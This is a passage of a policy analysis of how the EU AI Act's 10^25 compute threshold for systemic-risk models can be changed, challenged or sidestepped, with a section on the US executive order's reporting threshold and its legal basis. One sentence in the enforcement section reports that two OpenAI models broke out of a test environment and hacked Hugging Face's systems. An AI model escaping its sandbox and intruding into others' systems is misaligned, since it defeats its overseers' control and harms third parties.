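An action to annul a modest, well-explained change in the number would probably fail. EU judges usually overturn technical assessments only for a manifest error. In September 2025, the General Court dismissed Austria's challenge to the 2022 act on gas and nuclear investments. A challenger would have much better prospects if the Commission had skipped the consultation of national experts, given no real reasons, or replaced compute with a benchmark. A company can win when the Commission strays from the parent law, as Dyson did in 2018 over the vacuum-cleaner test, but by then the case had taken five years.

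### Suing the Commission for doing nothing

Article 265 of the Treaty covers the opposite complaint, that an institution has unlawfully failed to act. A member state, the Parliament or the Council would first have to formally call on the Commission to adopt a new threshold. The Commission would then have two months to define its position. If it did not, the complainant would have another two months to go to court.

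Companies and citizens have almost no chance of using this route, because a compute threshold applies to every provider. They can complain only about the failure to adopt an act that would have been addressed to them or would have concerned them directly and individually.

Even a government that sued the Commission for leaving the threshold at 10^25 would probably lose. Unlike Sweden in the case over hormone-disrupting chemicals, it could not point to a missed deadline. It would have to prove that the threshold had so clearly ceased to reflect the state of the art that no reasonable Commission could keep it. The Commission could answer that it was still studying the question, or that it could designate individual models instead, and a judge would be reluctant to overrule it.

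Even if it lost in court, the Commission would still choose the threshold itself. The court can declare that the Commission has broken the law, and the Commission must then comply, but the ruling would not set a new number. After Sweden won its case in December 2015, the Commission took until September 2017 to adopt the biocide criteria at issue. The formal request that comes before a lawsuit may be more useful to a dissatisfied government than the lawsuit, since it takes little effort and presses the Commission to explain within two months why it thinks 10^25 is still right.

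## How the EU rules can reach more or fewer models without changing the number

The European Commission can change which models are subject to the extra duties while the threshold stays at 10^25. It can designate a model below the threshold, exempt one above it, or revise its guidance on how companies count training compute. None of these steps needs a delegated act, so the Parliament and the Council have no chance to object.

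### Designating a model below the threshold

Designation matters most for an efficient model that performs like a much larger one. Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^24 operations and it matches the leading models on most tests. Read literally, Article 52 requires the company to notify the European Commission, because the model has high-impact capabilities. But in its online answers for companies, the Commission says it does not expect providers of models trained with less than 10^25 operations to notify it or meet the safety and security duties unless it has designated their model.

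If the Commission raised the threshold, the provider of a very capable model that lost the presumption could therefore wait for a designation before doing anything.

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The panel may send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for classification in Article 51 (European Commission, *Article 90*). The alert must describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and include a contact at the provider. At least 31 of the 60 members, a simple majority, must vote for it under the procedural rules in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The Commission may then demand information or test the model, but it does not have to designate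 it.

Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about concrete risks, not alerts that a model meets the conditions in Article 51. This is odd, since the second kind is about classification. It probably makes no practical difference, because the Commission can read any alert and then designate a model on its own initiative.

The panel was not much use during the first year of the rules. The European Commission has had the power to designate models since 2 August 2025, but when it announced the start of enforcement a year later, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the panel had only "recently" met for the first time.

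Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" of the Annex XIII criteria, so a model need not score highly on each one. The European Commission counts evaluations of a model's capabilities as one of these criteria. It has also written that autonomy or tool use can be decisive, which matters for models that work as agents. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

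The Commission may have difficulty designating a model that is widely used but not especially capable. Article 51(1)(b) allows designation for an "impact" equivalent to high-impact capabilities, but the Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to those capabilities. If the Commission designated a model mainly for its number of users, the provider could argue that the model lacks such capabilities and so cannot pose a systemic risk. A designation based on test results would be easier to defend.

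The European Commission can also designate a model whose provider crossed the threshold without notifying the Commission. In that case, under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the extra duties apply from when the model met the condition, and the provider risks a fine for failing to notify. When the Commission designates a model for its equivalent capabilities or impact, the duties start only when the Commission informs the provider.

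A provider whose model has been designated on the Annex XIII criteria can ask for a reassessment once six months have passed since the decision. It must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since then, such as competitors releasing much stronger models. The Commission must consider the request but may decline to reassess. If it does reassess and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

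Requesting a reassessment doesn't help a provider that thinks the Commission was wrong from the start, because its reasons would not be new. It would have to ask the EU courts to annul the decision. It could easily show that the decision concerns it, but the two-month deadline for going to court expires four months before it can request a reassessment.

### Releasing a model above the threshold

Article 52(2) lets a provider whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold contest its classification by arguing that, although the model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, it "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Since systemic risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, the Commission's guidelines also let a provider argue that its model doesn't have those capabilities.

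The provider therefore has to compare its model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. The Commission strongly advises it to describe, besides benchmark results, the model's architecture, size, training data and methods, the tools the model is likely to use and how much text it can process at once. The provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold, so the case is easier to make for a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations than for one trained with 10^26.

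The comparison gets easier for smaller developers as the frontier advances. A model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations might have been among the best in 2023, but a new one of that size could now be well behind. If the Commission routinely accepted such arguments, it would in effect raise the threshold one model at a time. The word "exceptionally" makes it hard to turn that into a general policy, as does uncertainty about which models count as the most advanced. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), an article on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, notes that the Commission keeps broad leeway to decide this.

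Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft of the decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. If the Commission then rejects the arguments, it confirms that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider's duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, those duties end only when the provider is notified. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to decide.

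If the facts behind an acceptance change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. The Commission can also designate the model later under the Annex XIII criteria. Article 52 gives a right of reassessment only to providers of designated models, so it doesn't cover a model that crossed the threshold, was at the frontier when the provider notified the Commission, and has since fallen behind.

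### The same model above and below 10^25

The guidelines' general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Most of the difficulty is in the exceptions. For example, suppose a hypothetical company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. Pre-training takes 6 × 10^11 × (1.2 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^24 operations.

Some of those tokens are synthetic. The company used its own older model, which has 400 billion parameters, to generate 3 trillion tokens, and kept the best tenth. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this required 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^12) = 2.4 × 10^24 operations. The other figures in the table are made up but plausible.

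| Work | Operations | Counted? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Writing the synthetic text, including the discarded 90% | 2.4 × 10^24 | Yes, if the text is private |
| Reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning | 1.0 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training a separate model to score answers during fine-tuning | 0.2 × 10^24 | No |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | 1.5 × 10^24 | No |
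| Training the older 400-billion-parameter model | 3.6 × 10^25 | No |

The counted total is 1.06 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If the company published the synthetic text online for anyone to use, it could leave out the compute used to generate it, and the total would fall to 8.2 × 10^24. The Commission makes this exception because nobody may be able to tell published synthetic text from other public data. But it lets a company escape the presumption by publishing a data set, without making its model weaker.

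If the Commission counted only the synthetic text that the company kept, the total would be about 8.4 × 10^24. If it instead added the compute used to train the older model, the total would be about 4.7 × 10^25. The second change would bring in a great many small models trained on the output of large ones. The Commission could try to make that change by deleting one line of its guidelines.

It has less room to narrow the count, because guidelines that left out pre-training, synthetic data generation or fine-tuning would contradict recital 111. Adding the older model's training is more open to dispute, because the recital covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", and the company may have trained the older model for different reasons.

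Compute also accumulates after release. The Commission treats everything a provider builds from one large pre-training run as the same model, even if the provider sells it under a new name. Suppose the company published its synthetic text, stayed at 8.2 × 10^24 and later used another 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning in an upgrade. That would bring the model to 1.02 × 10^25, and the company would have to notify the Commission.

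The same rule can postpone the duties for older models. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission accepts that a new release may still get the later deadline if it comes from an old pre-training run. Outsiders often can't tell which releases qualify, because companies don't usually publish the details of their training.

### General-purpose models and modified models

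The 10^25 threshold applies only to general-purpose models, so the number of models it reaches also depends on the definition of "general-purpose". The Act's definition has no compute figure, but in its guidelines the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. A chess program, a weather model or a speech transcriber falls outside the definition if that is all it does well, however much compute its developer used.

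The April 2025 draft set the figure at 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Within three months the Commission raised it tenfold, to 10^23, with no vote in the Parliament or the Council. Recital 98 describes models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general-purpose, and the Commission wanted the figure to reflect the compute that such training typically takes. It dropped several of its smaller examples because universities and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research. By the usual formula, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^22 operations after about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^23 after about 17 trillion.

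The Commission also changed its rule for companies that modify someone else's model. Under the draft, a company that modified a model with systemic risk would have become a provider if the modification used more than a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. According to Pinsent Masons, the AI Office assumed that no existing modification was that large. The final rule sets the limit at a third of the compute used to train the original model. A company that exceeds it takes on a provider's duties, and if the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too.

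For large models, the final rule is much looser than the draft. If training the original model took 5 × 10^26 operations, another company can use up to about 1.7 × 10^26 to modify it, fifty times the draft's limit. But if that company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is instead a third of 10^25. A developer that keeps its training compute secret may subject its customers to a stricter limit.

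The one-third rule can also leave a model above 10^25 with nobody responsible for the extra duties. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. The second company has used less than a third of the original compute, so the Commission would not normally treat it as a provider, and the first company's model is still below the threshold. If the first company had done all the training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission. The one-third figure is indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the second company had changed the model enough to become its provider.

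### Compared with amending the threshold

The table sets these methods beside a delegated act, using the drafting times estimated earlier.

| Method | Time needed | Legal force | Predictability for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the threshold | Roughly one to two years or more | Binding on every provider | High, since the number is public in advance |
| Designation | No fixed period | Binding on one provider | Low, since the Commission weighs many criteria |
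| Accepting a rebuttal | No fixed period | Frees one model, and the Commission can reverse it | Low, since the comparison changes with each new frontier model |
| Revising the guidelines | About three months in 2025, from consultation to publication | Not binding on providers or courts | Fairly high until the next revision |

Only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. If a company leaves out the training of an older model because the guidelines allow it, a judge could later rule that the Act requires it to be counted. The guidelines still matter in practice because the Commission bases its enforcement on them. EU judges have also held, in competition cases, that the Commission may not depart from its own published guidelines without good reasons. A company that followed the AI Act guidelines would therefore have a strong defence against a fine.

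Revising the guidelines is a sensible way to settle details such as how to treat discarded data, but a large change in who has the duties is poorly suited to this method because it would bypass the Parliament and the Council on a matter where the Act gives them a veto. Opponents could usually challenge the new guidance in court only after the Commission applied it to a particular company.

Staffing also limits decisions on single models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and cites a recommendation to expand supervision of general-purpose models to at least 160 people by 2030. A small unit can properly examine a few unusual models. But if dozens of ordinary models cross 10^25 and their providers all contest the presumption, changing the threshold once would be less work than writing a reasoned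 decision for each model.

As of early December 2026, no designation or accepted rebuttal has been made public. The Commission's August announcement of enforcement names no designated model. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, so a designation should eventually appear there. But Article 52 doesn't require it to publish its decisions on rebuttals, so it could have accepted one without outsiders knowing.

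The AI Office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and plans to use formal powers where those fall short, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* (2026). The first test of those powers concerns incidents at AI laboratories, according to the headline of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and not the classification of a model. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

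## What has been done about the EU threshold since 2024

The European Commission has never used its power to amend the 10^25 threshold. By early December 2026 it had apparently not published a draft amendment or opened a consultation on one. Yet two EU governments, the experts who wrote part of the EU's code of practice and a group of outside researchers working for the Commission had all asked it to change the threshold. Most public information about the Commission's plans comes from press reports, mainly by MLex, a news service that covers regulators.

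### The experts' statement of July 2025

The Commission published the code of practice for general-purpose models on 10 July 2025. Independent experts, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies only to models with systemic risk. The chairs and vice-chairs attached a statement to the chapter asking the Commission to deal with the threshold.

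The experts had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. That number came from the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers only the most advanced models. They accepted that the 10^25 threshold may have been right when it applied to a handful of models. But they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years, and most of those would not be among the most advanced.

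Updating the threshold was one of several remedies they proposed. They also wanted a "rapid and reliable" way for providers to contest the presumption, research into thresholds based on measures other than compute, such as capabilities, and a published statement of enforcement priorities. The statement would clarify that the extra duties cover only risks specific to the frontier. The Commission could have done much of this without a delegated act. Article 52 already lets providers contest the presumption, so a deadline for the Commission's answer would have helped make the process rapid.

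The statement does not specify what the new number should be. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says the chairs had publicly suggested 10^26. This account is second-hand, but the figure fits the chairs' assumption about the number of providers.

### France, Germany and the AI Board

The French and German governments' position is known only from press reports. Bertuzzi (2025) writes in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that both had pressed for a higher threshold to ease the regulatory burden on their own companies. Both had resisted binding rules for these models during the 2023 negotiations. Neither government appears to have published a proposal that specifies a new threshold.

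The experts and the two governments wanted the same change for different reasons. The experts wanted to single out the most advanced models, which would require the threshold to follow the frontier wherever the leading companies are. The governments wanted to spare French and German developers, so for them the threshold should stay above whatever those developers are training. These aims would conflict as soon as a European company trained a model at the frontier. The experts' reason is much closer to the wording of Article 51(3), which mentions the state of the art but not the cost to local industry.

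Bertuzzi also reported on 30 July 2025 that the Commission would tell the member states about its plan for the threshold at the AI Board's next meeting, on 18 September. The board has one representative from each member state and advises the Commission on the Act, including on draft delegated acts.

The European Commission's official list includes no meeting on that date. The board met on 30 June 2025 and then on 24 October. The Commission may have postponed the September meeting or briefed the governments some other way. The board does some business between its listed meetings. On 1 August 2025, for example, it joined the Commission in confirming that the code of practice was adequate, though the list has no meeting for that day.

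There seems to be no public account of what the Commission told the governments about the threshold, in September or later. The board has met six times since the MLex report, most recently on 18 November 2026. The Commission may well have briefed the governments privately.

### The Joint Research Centre's studies of October 2025

The Joint Research Centre is the Commission's in-house science service. It began an internal study of the Act's rules on general-purpose models after the political deal of December 2023, and concluded that the subject needed more scientific work. From September 2024 to June 2025 it ran a pool of 15 outside experts, working closely with the AI Office. In October 2025 the European Commission (2025) announced six studies by members of this pool.

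One study covers the compute threshold and another user numbers. The others cover how to recognise a general-purpose model, when a modified model counts as a new one, how to identify high-impact capabilities, and what can be learned about systemic risk from safety benchmarks. Together they cover most of what the Commission would need to know to redesign the classification rules. The experts also contributed to the July 2025 guidelines, so the Commission probably knew their views on compute well before the studies came out.

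In the study on compute, published in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. Their main reason is that a threshold of 10^25 would cover more models than the regulator can properly evaluate, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They would use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

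Nobody knew how many models the old threshold would cover. Erben and colleagues projected the total for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007 models. A small office could manage 25 models but not 2,007, so the case for acting quickly depended a lot on which projection one believed.

The study describes how a regulator might choose a threshold. The regulator would first decide how many leading models it wanted to cover and how many it had the staff to assess, then allow for growth until the next review. Because training compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, a threshold reviewed every six months has to allow for roughly a doubling. The study also suggests publishing non-binding forecasts of future thresholds to help developers plan, since training a model takes two to six months.

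Each review would look at the number of models above the threshold, recent gains in model capabilities, and the evidence on algorithmic efficiency. If evaluations kept finding little risk in the models covered, the regulator should raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues regard lowering it as a last resort, even once smaller models can do what only the largest could before, because a lower threshold would also cover many old models.

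The timetable does not fit the EU's procedure well. The Commission could review the threshold twice a year but could hardly change it that often, because a delegated act is likely to take most of a year at best. An act that took a full year would have to allow for four- to fivefold growth, not just a doubling.

The recommended figure has also aged. Between the political deal of December 2023 and the study's publication in October 2025, the largest training runs would have grown 13- to 19-fold at the rate the authors give:

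4^(22/12) ≈ 13 and 5^(22/12) ≈ 19

A tenfold increase would therefore have returned the threshold to roughly its original position relative to the frontier, or slightly lower. At the same rate, frontier training compute would have grown 64- to 125-fold by December 2026, three years after the deal. On that trend, a threshold in the original relative position would now be between about 6 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27.

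The paper says that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP might be reasonable if the Commission wanted to cover a broader range of models, but that its recommendation would probably have been different a year earlier. It leaves the Commission to decide whether the threshold should catch new models as they first reach a given scale or every model with a given level of capability, because science can't settle that question.

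The study's editors, who are Joint Research Centre staff, write that it gives the opinion of its authors, not that of the editors or the Commission. Press summaries can omit this distinction. For example, CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* attributes the companion study on user numbers to the Joint Research Centre itself.

### The simplification proposal of November 2025

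The European Commission could have proposed a change to the threshold on 19 November 2025, when it put forward the Digital Omnibus amendments to the AI Act. The compute threshold is not among the main changes listed in its explanatory memorandum. The most important of these would delay the rules for high-risk systems until standards are ready, extend small-company privileges to somewhat larger firms, and give the AI Office oversight of many AI systems built on general-purpose models.

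The omission was unsurprising because Bertuzzi had reported in July that the Commission preferred not to tie the threshold to its wider simplification of digital law, and that it could revise the number independently by delegated act. The memorandum does not discuss the choice, so the Commission's reasons have to be partly inferred.

Keeping the threshold change out of the omnibus gave the Commission more control, because the Parliament and the Council can rewrite a legislative proposal but not a delegated act. If the Commission had put 10^26 in the omnibus, they could have agreed on a different number or attached conditions to it. A dispute over frontier models might also have delayed the rest of the package, which the Commission wanted in force before the high-risk rules began to apply in August 2026.

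Changing the threshold in the proposal would also have been hard to reconcile with the Commission's decision not to carry out an impact assessment. The Commission's reason was that the amendments were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. The options for a new threshold include 3 × 10^25, 10^26 and an added test of capabilities, and each would put the extra duties on a different group of companies.

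The omnibus affected the threshold indirectly by giving the AI Office more work. The European Commission estimated that the new tasks would require 53 full-time staff, only 15 of whom it could find by moving people internally. These tasks were mostly separate from supervising models with systemic risk, but an office short of staff has more reason to want fewer models to supervise.

### The priority list of February 2026

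In February 2026 the Commission included a review of the compute threshold in an internal list of priorities for the delegated and implementing acts under the AI Act. An act on the procedure for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, including safeguards and fines, came first. The list also included rules for regulatory sandboxes (supervised settings for testing AI) and for the AI Office's role. This account comes from LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises a report by MLex, which saw the Commission's note.

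The Commission gave lower priority to energy reporting, codes of practice and the criteria for systemic risk, presumably those in Annex XIII for designating individual models. LexisNexis said it was unclear whether the Commission had ruled out adopting these measures in 2026.

Reviewing the threshold while setting the criteria aside is slightly odd. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, it would have to rely more on designation to cover efficient models below it, so clear criteria would matter more than they do now. However, the Commission can already designate models under the existing annex, and a single number is much quicker to revise than a list of criteria.

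A review could also end with the Commission deciding to keep the threshold at 10^25. On 9 April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. He expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the coming months. His article was a comment piece and did not report a new decision, but it is consistent with the February list.

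Bertuzzi presented the threshold as a test of whether the Act could keep up with the market without making the law unpredictable. That tension may help explain the Commission's caution, since providers were preparing for enforcement in August and a change announced that spring would have altered who needed to prepare. But leaving the threshold unchanged also created uncertainty, because a company with a model trained on 2 × 10^25 FLOP could not tell whether it would soon no longer need the safety programme it was paying for.

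On 22 May 2026, the Commission published the first of its regular reviews under Article 112(1) of the AI Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. That provision concerns the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses, so the Commission did not have to consider the compute threshold to complete the review.

### The final law and the start of enforcement

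The Parliament and the Council could have changed the threshold themselves while they negotiated the omnibus, but they did not. On 16 June 2026 the Parliament adopted only one amendment, a compromise that reflected a deal already made with the Council, according to the Council's record of the vote. The final regulation, published in July, leaves Article 51 unchanged.

This is weak evidence of whether the legislators were happy with 10^25, because the Commission had not asked them to reconsider it and already had the power to change it. They were certainly open to the argument that France and Germany had made. A recital in the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the new power over overlapping product rules as a way to make compliance easier and reduce administrative burden. The legislators applied that reasoning to high-risk systems and left the most advanced models to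 the Commission.

The Commission therefore began enforcement on 2 August 2026 with the original threshold. It could now demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible had 36 people. A year earlier, the experts behind the code had recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit. A staff of 36 would provide roughly two to four people per model for the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues had in mind, but with 200 models each person would have more than five to supervise.

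The start of enforcement may also have made a higher threshold harder to defend politically. Stan reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would probably not have freed OpenAI's leading models from the extra duties, but the Commission would have been loosening the rules for some other developers just after a very public failure at OpenAI.

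### The position in December 2026

The record up to early December 2026 contains advice and reported intentions, but no formal step towards an amendment.

| Step | Position | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outside study | Published in October 2025; recommends 10^26 | The study itself |
| Internal review | A reported priority for 2026; no published result | A press report of an internal note |
| Public consultation on a new number | None known | No published notice |
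| Draft delegated act | None known | No published draft |
| Amendment in force | None; the threshold is still 10^25 | The consolidated text of the Act |

No draft act or consultation on the threshold is known. A consultation would be public, but a draft may exist that outsiders have not seen, because the Commission can discuss early drafts privately with national experts. An act on the threshold would normally go through a public stage later, and the Commission has published drafts of other measures under the Act. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* responds to a published draft on how the AI Office will conduct enforcement proceedings for AI systems.

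The Commission does not seem to have publicly explained why it has not changed the threshold. It has never rejected the experts' argument, and its spokesperson had already conceded in 2025 that many models were probably above the threshold. Two plausible reasons are that it lacks staff and that it does not want to unsettle companies during the first months of enforcement. It may also not have decided what the threshold is for, a question Erben and colleagues left it to answer.

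## The 2023 US executive order and Commerce's power to redefine the threshold

The US Secretary of Commerce had much more freedom to change the American threshold than the European Commission has to change the EU's. Under section 4.2(b) of Executive Order 14110, the Secretary could raise, lower or replace the 10^26 figure without a vote in Congress and without showing that it was out of date. That power ended when President Trump revoked the order, less than fifteen months after President Biden signed it. By then, Commerce had only proposed its first set of conditions.

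### The power in section 4.2(b)

Section 4.2(b), as printed in the Federal Register, required the Secretary of Commerce to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the technical conditions that made a model or computing cluster reportable. The Secretary had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, but none of them had a veto.

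Until Commerce defined its own conditions, it had to apply the order's interim thresholds for models and computing clusters. The order gave Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports under section 4.2(a), but set no deadline for replacing the interim thresholds.

The phrases "as needed" and "on a regular basis" are slightly at odds. The most natural reading is that Commerce had to review the conditions regularly and change them when it saw a need. In practice only the president could hold Commerce to this. No company or campaign group could have enforced it in court, because the order, like most executive orders, ends with a clause saying it creates no enforceable rights.

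Commerce could easily have raised the threshold, because the order, unlike the EU AI Act, did not require the number to reflect the state of the art. It could have moved to 10^27 operations solely because it was receiving more reports than it could review.

Commerce could also have lowered the threshold a long way. The main limit was the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which includes having "at least tens of billions of parameters". By the usual formula, training a model with 20 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10^24 operations:

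6 × (2 × 10^10) × (1.2 × 10^13) ≈ 1.4 × 10^24

That is about a seventieth of 10^26. If a threshold had been set well below that level, most of the language models it covered would have been too small to meet the definition.

Commerce could also have replaced compute altogether with a test score, the type of training data or some combination, because the phrase "technical conditions" does not mention compute. A test of whether a model helps non-experts make biological weapons would arguably have suited the order better, since the order's definition depends on how well a model performs at dangerous tasks. But companies also had to report planned training, and those reports would still have required a threshold based on compute or something else a company knows before training.

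The order has no equivalent of the EU's procedure for designating a capable model that falls below the threshold. Commerce could do without one because the statute behind the order lets the government question any company directly.

### The parallel clause on cloud customers

Section 4.2(c) directed Commerce to propose, within 90 days, regulations requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. Each report would identify the customer and disclose the training run. Providers would also have to bar foreign companies from reselling their services unless those companies supplied the same information.

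Commerce also had to determine the technical conditions for these models and revise them "as necessary and appropriate". The clause names no departments for it to consult. The interim test was narrower than the one in section 4.2(b), under which exceeding 10^26 operations was enough. The interim test also required that the model be trained on a cluster that met the order's conditions for clusters, including that all the machines be in one data centre. A foreign customer that used 2 × 10^26 operations spread across two data centres would have fallen outside it.

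The two clauses also had different legal bases. Section 4.2(c) relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. Commerce could therefore have changed the conditions for cloud customers without changing those for domestic developers, or the reverse.

### The Defense Production Act as legal basis

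Congress had passed no law requiring companies to report AI training runs, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act for its domestic reporting requirement but did not specify a section. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from a legal research institute, identifies section 705 as the main one, and Commerce later cited that section too.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when this is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. This power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Presidents have delegated it to the Commerce Department, which uses it through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the bureau that also runs export controls.

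Before using the power, the government must define the scope and purpose of its inquiry and confirm that no responsible agency already has adequate data. It must normally keep the answers confidential if the company asks. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford 10^26 operations, but the prison term might deter its executives. A bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026 would raise the maximum fine to $100,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

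To set its conditions by regulation, Commerce would have had to follow section 709 of the Act, which exempts such regulations from the usual federal rulemaking statute but imposes similar requirements. The agency must publish the regulation, allow at least 30 days for public comment, consider every comment and publish written responses with the final version. In urgent and compelling circumstances, it can issue a temporary regulation first, but it must still take comments for 30 days before making the regulation final. The exemption does not cover the rulemaking statute's chapter on judicial review, so companies could still have gone to court.

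BIS could send chosen companies a mandatory survey without issuing a regulation, as it did in January 2024, and it could arguably have defined new technical conditions in the next survey. But a company that received no survey would not have known that it had anything to report. A standing duty on every company above a threshold required a published rule.

### Whether the order stretched the Act

Critics of the order argued that a law about production did not cover this kind of reporting. Neil Chilson, a technology-policy analyst, argued in testimony to Congress that the president lacked the authority to impose the order's obligations on private companies (The Washington Times, 2024). In his view, the order would let the government monitor a whole industry for risks unrelated to production.

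Mehra (2025) makes the objection most fully in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center. Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to help the government get the goods it needed for defense. Later presidents used it for things like minerals, vaccines and ventilators, usually in response to a shortage, but AI was not in short supply. Section 705 allows the government to gather information only to administer the Act, so Mehra argues that the reports required by the order had to help secure goods and services for national defense. They seemed better suited to preparing future AI regulation.

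Mehra adds that courts might apply the "major questions" doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of great economic or political significance. Mehra concedes that judges have mostly used the doctrine against agency regulations rather than executive orders.

Part of this case relies on the wrong passages of the order. To show that the order's purposes were vague, Mehra quotes aims such as labelling AI-generated content and preventing discrimination. These come from the opening sections, which cover all of the order's many subjects. Section 4.2(a) has a much narrower stated purpose, which is to ensure the continuous availability of safe, reliable and effective AI, including for national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure.

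BIS made the link to defense more specific in September 2024. It argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were already using AI, and that the government needed to know which companies were building the most capable models and whether those models were reliable and secure. It also wanted to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons. Mehra accepts that a president could lawfully require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign threats, a requirement fairly close to what BIS proposed.

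Before BIS published its reasons, LawAI called the public objections "legally dubious". One objection was that the Defense Production Act is about production, not restriction, and another was that AI is not a national emergency. But Section 705 does not require an emergency, and a duty to report does not directly restrict anything.

LawAI does see a problem with the duty's duration. BIS had mostly used section 705 for one-off studies of particular industries (its last on AI was in 1994), whereas the order required reports indefinitely and in peacetime. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush complained that such peacetime surveys would intrude on American businesses. His remark has no legal force, but it suggests that the order's use of the power was unusual. Lawfare later published a similar criticism, that using this part of the Act to govern frontier models goes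 against the marginal role Congress intended for it.

On the text alone, the government had the better argument, at least for a survey of companies whose models the armed forces might use. A permanent reporting system was more vulnerable to a legal challenge. LawAI knew of no lawsuit by July 2024, and President Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the question.

The legal basis also limited the conditions Commerce could set. For example, a threshold based on the number of consumers who use a model would have been hard to connect to defense production, even though "technical conditions" might have covered it.

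Republican views of the Defense Production Act have since shifted. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, points out that this would have meant using a far more coercive part of the Act than the reporting power, which Republicans had called overreach. He also thinks Biden's order makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all.

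### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS published its proposal in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024 (89 FR 73612). It was the only attempt to set conditions under section 4.2(b). BIS kept the main threshold but changed several details.

| Condition | Interim version in the order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
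| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Speed of a computing cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
| Network connecting the cluster | More than 100 gigabits per second | More than 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of the cluster | A single data centre | No condition |

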